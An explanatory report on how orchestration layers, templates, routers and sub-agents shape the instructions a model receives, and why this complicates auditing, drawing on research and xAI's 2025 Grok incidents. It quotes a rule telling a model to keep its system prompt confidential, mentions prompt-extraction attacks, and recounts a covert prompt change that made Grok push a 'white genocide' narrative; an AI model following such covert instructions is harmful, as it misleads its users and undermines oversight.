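# Accountability and auditability when an orchestration layer chooses a model's instructions

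## What is an orchestration layer, and who writes the instructions a model receives?

An orchestration layer is the software between the user of an AI product and the models the product runs on. It selects a model for each request, assembles the instructions that model receives, and passes results between components. When a person types a question into a bank's chat window, the question often goes to this software first instead of directly to a model. The model may then receive the question as two lines within several pages of text that the person did not write and cannot see.

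Several organisations may have written parts of that text, and in some products other models write part of it too. So if the answer is wrong, the conversation on the screen is poor evidence of why. An investigator needs to know which model answered, what instructions it had, and who or what wrote them. Auditability concerns whether anyone can find this out, and accountability concerns whether someone then answers for the error.

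### The parts of one product

A model here is a large language model, a program trained on a great deal of text that takes in text, called the prompt, and produces text in reply. A model on its own keeps no memory between calls. Apart from what it learned in training, anything meant to affect the answer (rules, earlier messages, documents, today's date) has to be in the prompt. Whoever assembles the prompt therefore has a lot of influence over the answer.

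Prompts usually have at least two parts. The user prompt contains the current request. The system prompt contains standing instructions that come before the request, that users normally do not see, and that the model is meant to prioritise. In an example from *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025), the system prompt includes the instruction to "provide healthy recipes", the user asks what to cook, and the model suggests only healthy food although the user never mentioned health. The system prompt takes precedence because developers train models to prioritise some instructions over others, as *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) explains. Training makes a model likely to follow this order but does not enforce it the way file permissions stop an ordinary user from editing a system file.

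Companies that build products on models rarely write a new system prompt for each request. They keep prompt templates, which are standard texts with gaps that software fills when a request comes in. The software fills some gaps through retrieval, which means it searches a store of documents and pastes matching passages into the prompt.

A product may also use several models, since larger ones tend to cost more and respond more slowly. A router selects which model handles each request, using fixed rules or a small model of its own. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, ChatGPT's router for a time sent sensitive parts of conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to slower "reasoning" models; in October 2025 OpenAI began sending them to GPT-5 Instant instead. A fallback sends a request to a second model when the first is blocked, overloaded or unavailable. From March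 2026, for example, paying ChatGPT users who reached their usage limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got GPT-5.4 mini. Routers and fallback rules are often part of a gateway, a server through which an organisation sends all its model requests, whichever company runs the models. The gateway typically holds the access keys, tracks spending and enforces limits.

An agent is a model that software runs in a loop with tools. The model writes a request, such as to search a database or send an email. The software carries it out and adds the result to the prompt, and the model continues until it produces a final answer. An agent can also hand part of its task to a sub-agent, which is another model, or another copy of the same one, working from a fresh prompt. The first model writes much or all of that prompt, and the sub-agent can start work without anyone reading it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues,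 2026) describes the resulting chain as running from user to agent to skill (a packaged capability, sometimes from a third party) to tool to service, possibly with a human approval along the way.

### An invented example: the mortgage assistant

The bank, the customer and the figures in this example are invented. A bank offers its customers a mortgage assistant that it bought from a software company. The software company built the assistant on two models from the same developer, one large and one smaller and cheaper. A cloud platform hosts both models.

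A customer owes £240,000 at a fixed rate of 4%, and the fixed period ends in four months. Her contract lets her repay 10% of the balance early without charge. The bank charges 3% on anything above that.

1. The customer types: "I have £60,000 saved. Should I pay it off my mortgage now or wait until my fixed rate ends?"
2. A classifier, which is a small model that sorts questions by topic, labels the question "interest rates". The label "early repayment" would have fitted better.
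3. The orchestration layer picks the prompt template for "interest rates". The software company wrote the template and the bank added a paragraph about tone and products. The "early repayment" template includes an instruction to check the customer's contract for charges. This one does not.
4. Retrieval adds a rate table from the bank's documents. A note under the table reads "no early repayment charge", which is true of the new mortgages in the table and false of the customer's own.
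5. The router sends the request to the cheaper model, because its rules treat questions about interest rates as simple.
6. The cheaper model, acting as the lead agent, divides the task and writes instructions for a sub-agent: work out the interest saved by repaying £60,000 today, and assume no early repayment charge.
7. The sub-agent does the sum correctly, on that assumption, and returns a saving of about £800.
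8. The lead agent writes the answer. The customer reads that she should repay now and that doing so will cost her nothing.

She follows the advice. Her free allowance is £24,000, so the bank charges her £1,080, which is 3% of the remaining £36,000. She saves £800 in interest, but the charge leaves her £280 worse off than if she had waited, before counting the interest her savings would have earned.

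The error is hard to trace to one broken part, because the sub-agent's arithmetic was right, the rate table was accurate for the products it covered, and the router followed its rules. A better label in step 2 would probably have prevented the error. A more careful model in step 6 might have too, as might a template in step 3 that always required checking the contract.

### The parties, and what each can see

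Five parties contributed to the customer's answer. The table shows a typical arrangement, but contracts can let each party see more or less.

| Party | In the example | What it can write or change | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The company that trained both models | The models themselves, their baseline rules, updates to them | What the product is for and how its software picked the model |
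| Cloud platform | The company that hosts the models | Hosting settings, filters, recommended prompt wording | Why the prompt that arrives has the content it has |
| Integrator | The software company | The classifier, templates, routing rules and sub-agent set-up | The developer's training and any hidden baseline instructions |
| Deploying organisation | The bank | Its own paragraph in the template, the documents open to retrieval | Often the rest of the template, the routing rules and the sub-agent's instructions |
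| User | The customer | Her question, and in some products saved preferences | Everything except her question and the answer |

One company may fill several of these roles. OpenAI trains the models behind ChatGPT and also builds ChatGPT. A bank with its own engineers could be its own integrator.

Research on system prompts supports the last column fairly well. *Position is Power* (Neumann et al.) describes a layered arrangement in which the model developer writes the first instructions and others can only append to them, each seeing only its own additions. The researchers faced the same limit when they tested six commercial models through the interfaces that developers sell to businesses. They could set the prompts that an integrator would set, but could not access the developers' underlying prompts.

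Asking a model for its system prompt is unreliable, because the prompt may include an instruction not to reveal it. Microsoft suggested that customers of its Azure OpenAI Service, a cloud platform for OpenAI's models, use a system prompt instructing the model to "respectfully decline" to reveal its rules because they are "confidential and permanent". Most developers of large general models keep their system prompts confidential, according to Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, although some publish them. Developers can also change a prompt at short notice, so the one published in May may not be the one used for an answer in June.

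*Position is Power* goes further and suggests that in some supply chains nobody is in a good position to know everything the model has been told. But an integrator that assembles all requests on its own servers has nearly all of the text when it sends them. In the example, the software company could have kept everything from step 2 to step 8, and would have lacked only what the developer had added or trained in. If it had instead rented a ready-made agent service, the sub-agent's instructions in step 6 might never have passed through its servers.

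### The prompt stack and its order of priority

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh call all the instructions a model receives for one request the prompt stack. These instructions come from different authors and have different levels of priority. In their account, the developer's baseline rules are at the top. Next come instructions from the integrator and the deploying organisation, which specialise the model for a particular use. The user's saved preferences are at the bottom, and any instructions above can constrain them.

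OpenAI publishes the order it intends for its own models in a document called the Model Spec, its public description of how those models should behave. The current version dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI released it with an announcement titled *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The order of authority in it goes back to September 2025. Before then, OpenAI had given its "Platform" and "System" levels equal standing; it renamed the first "Root" and placed it on top. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the previous one and found this chain of command "fundamentally unchanged". From highest to lowest, the levels are:

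- Root: rules that nothing in a conversation can override. The Model Spec is their only source.
- System: further rules from OpenAI, which developers and users cannot override either.
- Developer: instructions from whoever builds on the model.
- User: instructions from the person using the product, together with principles in the Spec that this person can explicitly set aside.
- Guideline: weak defaults, which give way even to an implicit sign that the user wants something else.

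Much of the industry uses "system prompt" to mean the text that an integrator puts ahead of the user's message, but OpenAI ranks that text at the Developer level, not the System level. The template in step 3 would rank there, below anything from OpenAI and above the customer's question.

OpenAI assigns a level of authority to its own policies as well as to other people's messages. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* gives two examples. If a user asks for help making a bomb, a hard rule should override the request. A request for a comic insult should generally override the policy against abusive language, because that policy has lower authority. OpenAI can also move a policy between levels. In the October revision, it moved the principle that a model should control and communicate the side effects of its actions from Root to User, which lets users explicitly set the principle aside.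 Mowshowitz regretted the change.

An orchestration layer complicates the scheme because much of the text in a prompt comes from neither a developer nor a user in the ordinary sense. Retrieved documents and tool results are the clearest examples. OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that its models may sometimes treat relevant tool outputs as having implicit authority, when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. Mowshowitz reports a newer note that a model should not get around restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly.

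Neither provision would clearly have caught the mistake in the mortgage example. The note under the rate table in step 4 was only reference text. In step 6 the lead agent turned it into an instruction, and the orchestration layer put that instruction in a part of the sub-agent's prompt where instructions belong. To the sub-agent, the false assumption would look much like a rule the bank had written. The priority order ranks the positions in a prompt, and the integrator's software puts text into those positions.

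The order also describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade article, quotes OpenAI's warning that deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". The order covers only OpenAI's models. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's counterpart for its Claude models, the Claude Constitution, as emphasizing character and virtue where OpenAI's document relies on rules of action. A router that switches between two developers' models may therefore also switch the rules for resolving conflicts between instructions.

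### The accountability horizon

In 2023, Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh named the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which an organisation cannot see along the supply chain of algorithms it depends on. Past that point, the organisation does not know who its suppliers' suppliers are or what they contribute, so it cannot check their work or explain it to anyone else. Visibility is also limited in the other direction, because model developers do not necessarily know all the ways others use their models, as Neumann and colleagues point out in *Position is Power*.

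*AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) represents a supply chain as a directed graph *G* = (*V*, *E*). Each node in *V* is a component, such as a model or a dataset, together with the organisation that owns it. An edge in *E* runs from one component to another that depends on it. The ancestors of a component *v* are all the components with a path to *v*. If the owner of *v* knows its ancestors only up to *m* steps away, the owner cannot see interactions between ancestors further away than that. The paper covers only models and datasets, but prompt templates and routers can also be nodes, and they make the chain longer.

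Hidden interactions can do harm even when every component works as its maker intended. Suppose the bank buys a second product from a different company to check the mortgage assistant's answers, and both products turn out to use the same small model. The bank believes it has an independent check because it knows only its two direct suppliers, so *m* is 1, and the shared model is two steps away. A weakness in that model, such as a tendency to misread notes under tables, could then both cause the error and keep the second product from catching it.

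Seeing further would not by itself give the bank control. Hopkins and colleagues define "dispersed control" as the situation in which someone upstream can affect *v* in a way that no adjustment at *v* can reverse. If the model developer updated the small model and its handling of tables got worse, the bank could keep rewriting its paragraph in the template and still not get the old behaviour back. Passing information down the chain also has limits. In one of the paper's two case studies, explanations of a model's decisions became less faithful as the supply chain grew longer and wider.

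The horizon is partly a matter of choice. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) attributes the separation of knowledge between suppliers mostly to commercial confidentiality, which a contract could in principle loosen. But it adds two causes that better disclosure would not fix. A supplier may not know that it has created a risk, and a risk may arise only from the way several suppliers' technologies interact once the product is in use. The mortgage error is roughly of the last kind, because the note under the table did no harm until it was combined with a particular template and a particular model. It is harder to say how long real chains are, or where the horizon falls for a typical bank or hospital, because *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) reports that empirical documentation of the relationships between the organisations involved is still underdeveloped.

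### Accountability, auditability and auditing

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably. Accountability is the goal, and it is met when an auditor can determine whether a system complied with its policy and can assign responsibility for a violation. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing means using that evidence to reconstruct what happened, check it against the policy and assign responsibility.

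In the bank's case, the policy might require the assistant to check the customer's contract before giving any advice about repayment. The system is auditable if, months later, the label from step 2, the template, the rate table, the name of the model and the sub-agent's instructions all still exist and nobody could have altered them undetected. Auditing is an investigator's examination of those records. If the software company kept only the question and the answer, even a skilled and well-funded investigator could establish little more than that the advice was wrong.

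Nian and colleagues conclude that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which they divide into five conditions that a record must meet. They distinguish auditability from alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. Better alignment makes bad answers less likely but leaves no evidence about those that still occur.

Compensation alone would not provide accountability as Nian and colleagues define it. The bank could promise to compensate every customer who loses money by following the assistant's advice, and the customer would receive her £280 without anyone opening a log. But nobody would know which rule the system had broken or which component to repair, and the next customer with the same question could get the same answer. Their definition also leaves a gap, because an audit in their scheme identifies a responsible component or chain of components, but not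 which organisation should answer for it. An investigator who traces the false assumption to the lead agent in step 6 still has to work out whether responsibility lies with the software company that set up the agent, the bank that supplied the table or the developer that trained the model.

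## How are the instructions chosen, and how much do they change the answer?

To find out who is responsible for an instruction, an investigator first needs to know who wrote it, which depends on how it got into the prompt. In the mortgage example, two companies, a classifier and the lead agent all shaped the instructions, which reached a model as ordinary text.

### Ways into the prompt, and who counts as the author

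The simplest arrangement is to send the same fixed text with every request. The organisation that maintains the text is its author, and a version history can usually show which employee made each change and when. Long prompts accumulate many such changes. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Drew Breunig reviewed the 17,000-word system prompt of Anthropic's Claude and found many "hotfixes", passages added to deal with problems discovered after release. One instructed Claude, whose knowledge ended in October 2024, to recognise Donald Trump as president.

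Some models come with a default system prompt, so an integrator may be sending instructions that nobody on its staff has read. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) covers image generators that first pass the user's request through a language model with such a prompt. When the researchers removed the prompt, the model's intermediate version of the request contained far fewer demographic terms and stayed about as close to the original meaning as before. The default prompt had apparently been leading the model to add characteristics that the user never mentioned.

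When a classifier picks the template, people write each template but a program decides which one a customer gets. Both templates in the mortgage example could have passed a careful review, because the "interest rates" text was good for questions about interest rates. Whoever defined the labels and tested the classifier comes closest to being the author of the choice.

Software can also assemble instructions from stored information about the user, such as a name, saved preferences or notes from earlier conversations. The user supplied the facts, but the integrator decided which to include and how to word them. The wording can matter. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared four ways of signalling a user's demographic group: first name, dialect, earlier conversation and explicit description. It presented the names and descriptions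 as if they were saved memories. The cues led to inconsistent conclusions about bias. An integrator that tests its product with explicit descriptions may therefore learn little about how the product treats customers known only by name.

When one model writes instructions for another, no person has chosen the words. In the mortgage example, the harmful sentence did not appear in anything the software company wrote. The company is still the closest human author, because it set up the lead agent, wrote that agent's instructions and let it brief sub-agents without a check.

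Automatic prompt optimisation is designed to remove the human writer. An optimiser typically starts with a draft prompt and a set of test questions with known good answers. A model proposes variations on the draft, software scores each one on the test questions, and the best go into the next round. People choose the questions and the scoring method, but the final wording is whatever scored highest. Rick Battle and Teja Gollapudi, quoted by Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, described such prompts as "remarkably different from anything a human practitioner would be likely to generate". Other researchers in the same review report that optimised prompts improve performance, or warn that they can drift from the intended meaning. If the bank asked why its prompt contained a strange sentence, the software company might have no reason to give except that the sentence raised the test score.

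### The same information in two places

Models respond to where text appears in a prompt as well as to its wording. In *Position is Power*, Neumann and colleagues tested this with information about who the user is, given as one of 50 demographic descriptors such as "Christian", "socialist" or "union leader". They based the descriptors mainly on the categories of personal data that EU law specially protects. They tested six commercial models, a larger and a smaller one from each of three developers: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from OpenAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku from Anthropic, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash-8B from Google.

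The descriptor appeared in either the system prompt or the user's message. In two further conditions, the prompt only implied the identity through likes, habits and values, which GPT-4o drafted and the researchers reviewed. A control condition gave no identity.

In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups, for each of the 50 kinds of user. A separate program scored every description for negative sentiment. If *s*(*i*, *j*) is the score when the model describes group *j* to audience *i*, the measure of bias for that group is the gap between its worst and best treatment:

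*B*(*j*) = maxᵢ *s*(*i*, *j*) − minᵢ *s*(*i*, *j*)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model's description of centrists scores 0.7 when the reader is a socialist and 0.1 when the reader is a centrist, and every other audience falls between. The gap is 0.6. The researchers averaged these gaps over all 50 groups, then subtracted the average for user prompts from the average for system prompts. With explicit descriptors, the differences were:

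| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | −0.003 | 0.227 | 0.062 |
| Larger model | 0.127 | 0.335 | 0.197 |

In five of the six models, descriptions varied more with the audience when the identity was in the system prompt (a positive number), while GPT-4o mini showed practically no difference. The effect was larger in the bigger model of each pair. Hints had less influence than explicit descriptors. They produced differences of 0.109 and 0.166 for Anthropic's smaller and larger models, and −0.041 and 0.042 for Google's.

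Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the most striking examples. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, it wrote that centrists help to perpetuate "economic inequality and worker exploitation". For a nationalist, it wrote that centrists lack "courage and conviction". When the users identified themselves in their own messages, they got much the same neutral paragraph about people who take ideas from both sides.

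The two versions differed in wording as well as position. The user's message contained only "I am" and the descriptor. The system prompt identified the user and added that the model should answer in a way that "stays true to the nature of this identity". A model that slants its description of centrists towards a socialist reader could be following that added instruction. Larger models may have shown bigger differences because they follow such instructions better. The experiment shows that a short hidden instruction about the audience can change descriptions a great deal, but it cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the extra words.

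For the second experiment, on decisions, the researchers wrote 40 scenarios in eight areas, including healthcare, loans and disaster relief, and asked each model to rank four cases in each scenario by priority. The cases were alike except that each had a stronger claim on one attribute, such as medical urgency or time on the waiting list. With 50 descriptors and 40 scenarios, each model produced up to 2,000 rankings per condition.

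The researchers compared rankings using Kendall's τ, which compares the order of each pair of cases. If there are no ties, τ is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. In an organ transplant scenario, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the patients A, C, B, D when the system prompt identified the user as Black, and A, B, C, D when the user's message gave that information instead. Only B and C changed order, so five of the six pairs matched and τ is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The model also switched into slang when the information was in the system prompt.

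Explicit identities in the system prompt moved rankings further from the control than the same identities in user messages, in every model except Claude 3.5 Haiku. With hints instead of explicit identities, user messages moved rankings more in the larger models. Neumann and colleagues plot the effect sizes but do not tabulate them, and in one place they describe the deviations for the two positions as similar, so the difference is probably modest.

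They call the result allocative bias, a term for unequal distribution of resources between groups, but the design does not support a claim that strong. The identity belonged to the person asking for help with the ranking, and the candidates had no demographic characteristics. The changed rankings show that a fact about the person asking altered an answer it should not have affected, but not that any group received less. The control also had only one ranking per scenario, so it is unclear how often a model would have reordered the cases if asked the same question twice.

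### Newer models

All six models date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have repeated the bias comparison on current models, but later studies test parts of the question.

In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) point out that earlier comparisons of system prompts with user messages changed several features at once, because a system prompt usually comes first, has a special role in the input format and reads like a policy. They kept the wording of instructions fixed and varied each feature separately in 14 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) from the Qwen 3, Qwen 3.5 and gpt-oss families. Their scenarios contained up to five incompatible instructions, such as five ways of capitalising the same field names. The instructions came from an operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool result or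 a saved memory note. Software scored about 1.9 million replies by which instruction they followed.

The tests covered 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, because some models were run both with and without step-by-step reasoning. When two conflicting lines shared one message, models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the combination. When the same lines came in separate messages, they followed the first 23% to 63% of the time. When an operator's policy at the start of the system message conflicted with later lines, every Qwen model mostly followed the later lines, while the gpt-oss models mostly followed the policy when they acted. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, all 26 combinations followed an opening policy over conflicting lines less often when it was in the system message (the developer message in gpt-oss) than when it was a labelled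 user message, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

The studies agree that moving a text can change the answer, but whether the text gains or loses influence in the system prompt seems to depend on the model. This is evidence against concluding from *Position is Power* that text in the system prompt always has more influence. The studies do not flatly contradict each other, because they use different models and tasks, and background information about a user is not the same as a command.

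Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found the same dependence in a group that includes newer commercial models. He gave Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two Qwen models between 10 and 160 checkable rules, such as a word limit or a required opening, either in the system prompt or in the user's turn. With 160 rules, putting them in the system prompt helped two of the five models and hurt two others. The number of rules mattered more than their position. With 80 or more, no model produced a single reply that followed them all, in either position. A company that adds a rule after each complaint could reach 80 without noticing.

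Small changes in wording can also matter. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) covers 47 models answering medical questions. Without added instructions, the models introduced a patient characteristic absent from the question, such as race or income, in 0.7% of answers. Adding one instruction about diversity, equity and inclusion raised that share to 33.1%. Adding nonsense text left it at 0.7%, so the length of the prompt alone was not the cause. Different phrasings of the instruction produced rates between 14% and 56%. Most of the additions were harmless, but a few changed the answer. Someone writing such an instruction would presumably want patients to be treated more fairly, and would have little reason to expect the model to invent details about them.

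### What researchers claim instructions can do

*Prompt Governance?*, by Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, reviews research on system-level instructions, meaning those that persist across conversations, outrank other instructions or settle conflicts between them. The three researchers searched the Scopus database for work from 2022 to 2025 and found 923 records. After removing duplicates and unsuitable entries, they screened 746 abstracts, read 373 papers in full and kept 287. They extracted these papers' claims about what instructions achieve and sorted them into eight kinds of goal. The first six in the table concern the system's behaviour, and the last two concern the prompt itself.

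| Goal | Claims that instructions help | Claims that they fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Stating values explicitly can reduce unsafe answers | Models follow built-in values more reliably than ones a user defines |
| Accessibility | People can change behaviour by editing text | People can read the text and still fail to predict its effect |
| Adaptability | Instructions can fit a model to a field, policy or persona | Models lose track of instructions in long or conflicting prompts |
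| Performance | Good instructions raise accuracy on some tasks | Some studies find no measurable effect |
| Stability | Explicit priorities keep behaviour consistent | Models sometimes follow a lower-priority instruction more reliably |
| Security | Defensive instructions block many attacks | Attackers can often extract the prompt or use one to attack |
| Implementation | Automatic optimisation can produce usable prompts | Optimised prompts can drift from their intended meaning |
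| Auditability | Documentation and standard tests make prompts traceable | Effects often fail to carry over to another model or phrasing |

Opposing claims in the same row may both be right, but about different models or tasks. The review collects researchers' claims without re-running their tests, so it cannot settle which claims hold for which models or tasks. An auditor faces the same uncertainty with any particular prompt, because the text of an instruction does not show whether the model complied. The text does show what its writer wanted, though for an optimised prompt it may not show even that.

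Neumann, Sargeant and Singh use the term "compliance illusion" for one result of confusing the two, in which a prompt suggests that the system meets a rule but the system's behaviour does not reliably meet it. Suppose the bank's template had told the assistant to check the contract before discussing repayment. An auditor could have marked that requirement as met, and the customer could still have received the same bad advice. The answer would probably not have revealed the problem. When Laddha and colleagues searched for phrases that flag or hedge a conflict between two instructions, they found them in at most 2.9% of the replies that followed one of the two.

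The prompt is still worth having because an auditor can run it with and without a suspect line and compare the answers. To do this, the auditor needs access to the same model and the exact text it received, which is one reason to log prompt versions. The auditor also needs to repeat the runs, since a single changed answer may be due to chance.

### Grok in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to people who mention it in posts on the social network X. In 2025, changes to its instructions altered its public behaviour several times, leaving an unusually visible record of how much hidden instructions can change what a chatbot says.

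In February 2025, users discovered an instruction that kept Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed a former OpenAI employee on its staff and removed the instruction. In tests that April, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of the two men, even though xAI said the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The Decoder suspected other controls, such as further training of the model. If so, reading every version of the prompt would not have revealed them.

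The next change came on 14 May, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time by xAI's account. For several hours that day, Grok answered unrelated questions with remarks about an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Someone who asked about the baseball player Max Scherzer's salary got a discussion of farm murders. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI attributed this to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's prompt that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had circumvented the company's prompt review process. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, add checks to prevent employees from changing a prompt without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

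Outsiders could easily verify the behaviour but could only infer its cause. *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler documented it, and Gizmodo and CNBC confirmed it independently. Before xAI's statement, Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta said in 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* that he suspected the system prompt, because a subtler intervention in the model would have affected only relevant questions. Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the prompt but thought a faulty round of further training was possible. If xAI's account is accurate, the system prompt was the cause, but neither researcher could check.

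The wording of the change remains uncertain. Futurism's *Smoking Gun?* reported that Grok gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as its "verbatim" instructions, including one to accept the genocide narrative as real and reflect it "even if the query is unrelated". The text fits Grok's behaviour well, but Platformer warned that a chatbot can invent such a text, and xAI did not disclose the actual wording. xAI also did not name the person responsible or, as heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt* noted, explain how that person had such extensive access without anyone noticing at first. Somebody also deleted many of Grok's replies, which removed part of the public evidence.

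In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced the problem to the software that supplied Grok's instructions. According to its explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July unexpectedly restored a set of instructions that xAI had retired. These affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also quotes xAI as saying that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model".

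xAI's engineers had the full text of the instructions but could not tell by reading it which ones had caused the problem. They removed parts of the system to see what changed, a method called ablation, and identified three passages. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which a reader might have suspected. The other two were instructions to understand and reflect the tone of a post, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging, which would look harmless in most customer service prompts. According to xAI, the three together led Grok to reinforce whatever a thread already contained, including hate speech.

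Outsiders had meanwhile suspected a different instruction. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reported that over the 4 July weekend xAI had changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". xAI blamed other lines, including the sentence about offending people. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* on his software blog, looked for that sentence in the history of the prompts xAI had published since May and did not find it. He also noted that xAI updated the published collection by hand, so it could differ from what the bot was using.

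Automatic publication would have fixed only part of this. xAI's published prompts are mostly files in Jinja, a language for writing prompt templates. A reader can see the gaps in a template and the conditions for filling them, but not the finished text that a particular request produced. xAI said the July fault was in code that added instructions on the way to the model. To check this, an outsider would have needed that code, the retired lines, the users' posts as the model received them, and certainty about which model wrote the replies.

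## How does a router choose the model, and is the user told?

Software often picks the model for a request after the user sends it, and a user who chose a model by name from a menu can still get an answer from a different one. The requested model is the one named in the request, and the served model is the one that produced the answer. An investigator who wants to test a suspect instruction by removing it, as xAI's engineers did with Grok, needs to know the served model, because the same instruction can affect two models differently.

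### From request to model

*vLLM Semantic Router* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes routing software that works in three stages. The first stage extracts signals, which are measurements of the request. Four of the thirteen signal types are simple checks that take less than a millisecond: keywords, language, length and the user's access rights. The other nine need a neural network and take 10 to 120 milliseconds. They include the subject, the complexity, the presence of personal data and signs of a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards). Each check returns a yes or no, with a confidence between 0 and 1.

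In the second stage, the software checks the signals against a list of decisions. Each decision is a Boolean formula that combines signals with AND, OR and NOT. If several formulas are true, the software picks the one with the highest priority or confidence.

The third stage carries out the actions attached to that decision. Each decision has its own candidate models and its own plugins. Plugins that run before the model can return a fixed reply, reuse a stored answer to a similar question, add retrieved documents or add text to the system prompt. If the request still needs a model, a selection algorithm picks one of the candidates. Plugins that run after the model can check its answer for invented facts.

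Suppose the software company behind the mortgage assistant had written two decisions, with the first taking priority:

- *Repayment*: the message contains "early repayment" OR "repayment charge". Use the large model and the "early repayment" template.
- *Simple rates question*: the subject is interest rates AND NOT complex. Use the small model and the "interest rates" template.

In a system like this, a single rule can choose both the model and its instructions. The customer asked whether to "pay it off my mortgage now". Her message contains neither phrase, so the first formula is false. If the classifiers rate her question as simple, the second is true, and she gets the cheaper model and the template that lacks an instruction to check her contract.

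An investigator with the signal values could retrace the formula exactly. The values are harder to explain, because a neural network produces the output "not complex". Some values may not exist, since the software computes only the signals that an active decision uses.

Liu and colleagues use information theory to explain the purpose of signals. If *K* models are equally plausible, the uncertainty about which one to use is log₂ *K* bits, or 3 bits for eight models. A signal that rules out half of them removes one bit. The design also allows feedback to shift priorities and model weights towards choices that led to better answers. The same question could then go to different models in different months, so an investigator would need the settings from the day of the answer.

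Microsoft's *Model Router* uses a trained model, rather than readable rules, to send each prompt to one of 18 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta and xAI. The customer chooses a Balanced, Cost or Quality mode, and the router picks the model. Microsoft presents it as an advantage that the underlying model can change without any change to the application. This saves engineers work, but an integrator may never have decided which developer's model answers a given type of question, or whose rules for conflicting instructions apply.

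### Four reasons to switch

Routers switch models for at least four reasons, and one product may combine them all.

| Purpose | What sets it off | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | The request looks easy, or the user has reached a limit | A tool for programmers tries the cheapest model first |
| Quality | The request looks hard | ChatGPT passes a difficult question to a slower reasoning model |
| Availability | A model or its host is overloaded or down | A gateway sends the request to another company's model |
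| Safety | A classifier flags the content | Claude Fable 5 hands a question about malware to an older model |

The reason a router chose a model matters to the person affected, who might accept a weaker model during an outage but object to one chosen to save the company money. The model's name does not reveal that reason, so a useful record needs both.

Some products separate the reasons for switching models. When an integrator sets up fallbacks through Anthropic's API (the interface other companies' software uses to call its models), only a safety classifier can trigger one. If the requested model is overloaded or has a server error, the API returns an error to the integrator, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. Microsoft's router, by contrast, handles both quality and outages through one address.

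Safety routing can also move a user to either a stronger or a weaker model. For a time, OpenAI sent distressed users to models that reasoned for longer, while Anthropic sends risky technical questions to models that know less. A user told only that "a safety system" changed the model cannot tell whether the answer got better or worse.

### The GPT-5 router

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it consisted of several models. According to OpenAI's system card, a published report on a model's abilities and risks, a fast model answered most questions and a reasoning model answered the harder ones. A router chose between them based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once a user reached a usage limit, smaller versions of both models took over.

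OpenAI kept training the router on when people switched models by hand, which responses they preferred and how often answers were correct. Someone who does not realise that a weaker model has answered has no reason to switch, so some of the router's mistakes would never have appeared in the data on manual switching.

OpenAI described the router in its launch post and system card, but *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) reported that many users still assumed GPT-5 was a single model. Users complained about a lack of control, and some suspected deliberate deception. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promoted the router as a solution to the "very confusing mess" of the model menu. Within days, OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o for some subscribers, raised usage limits and said it had fixed faults in the routing.

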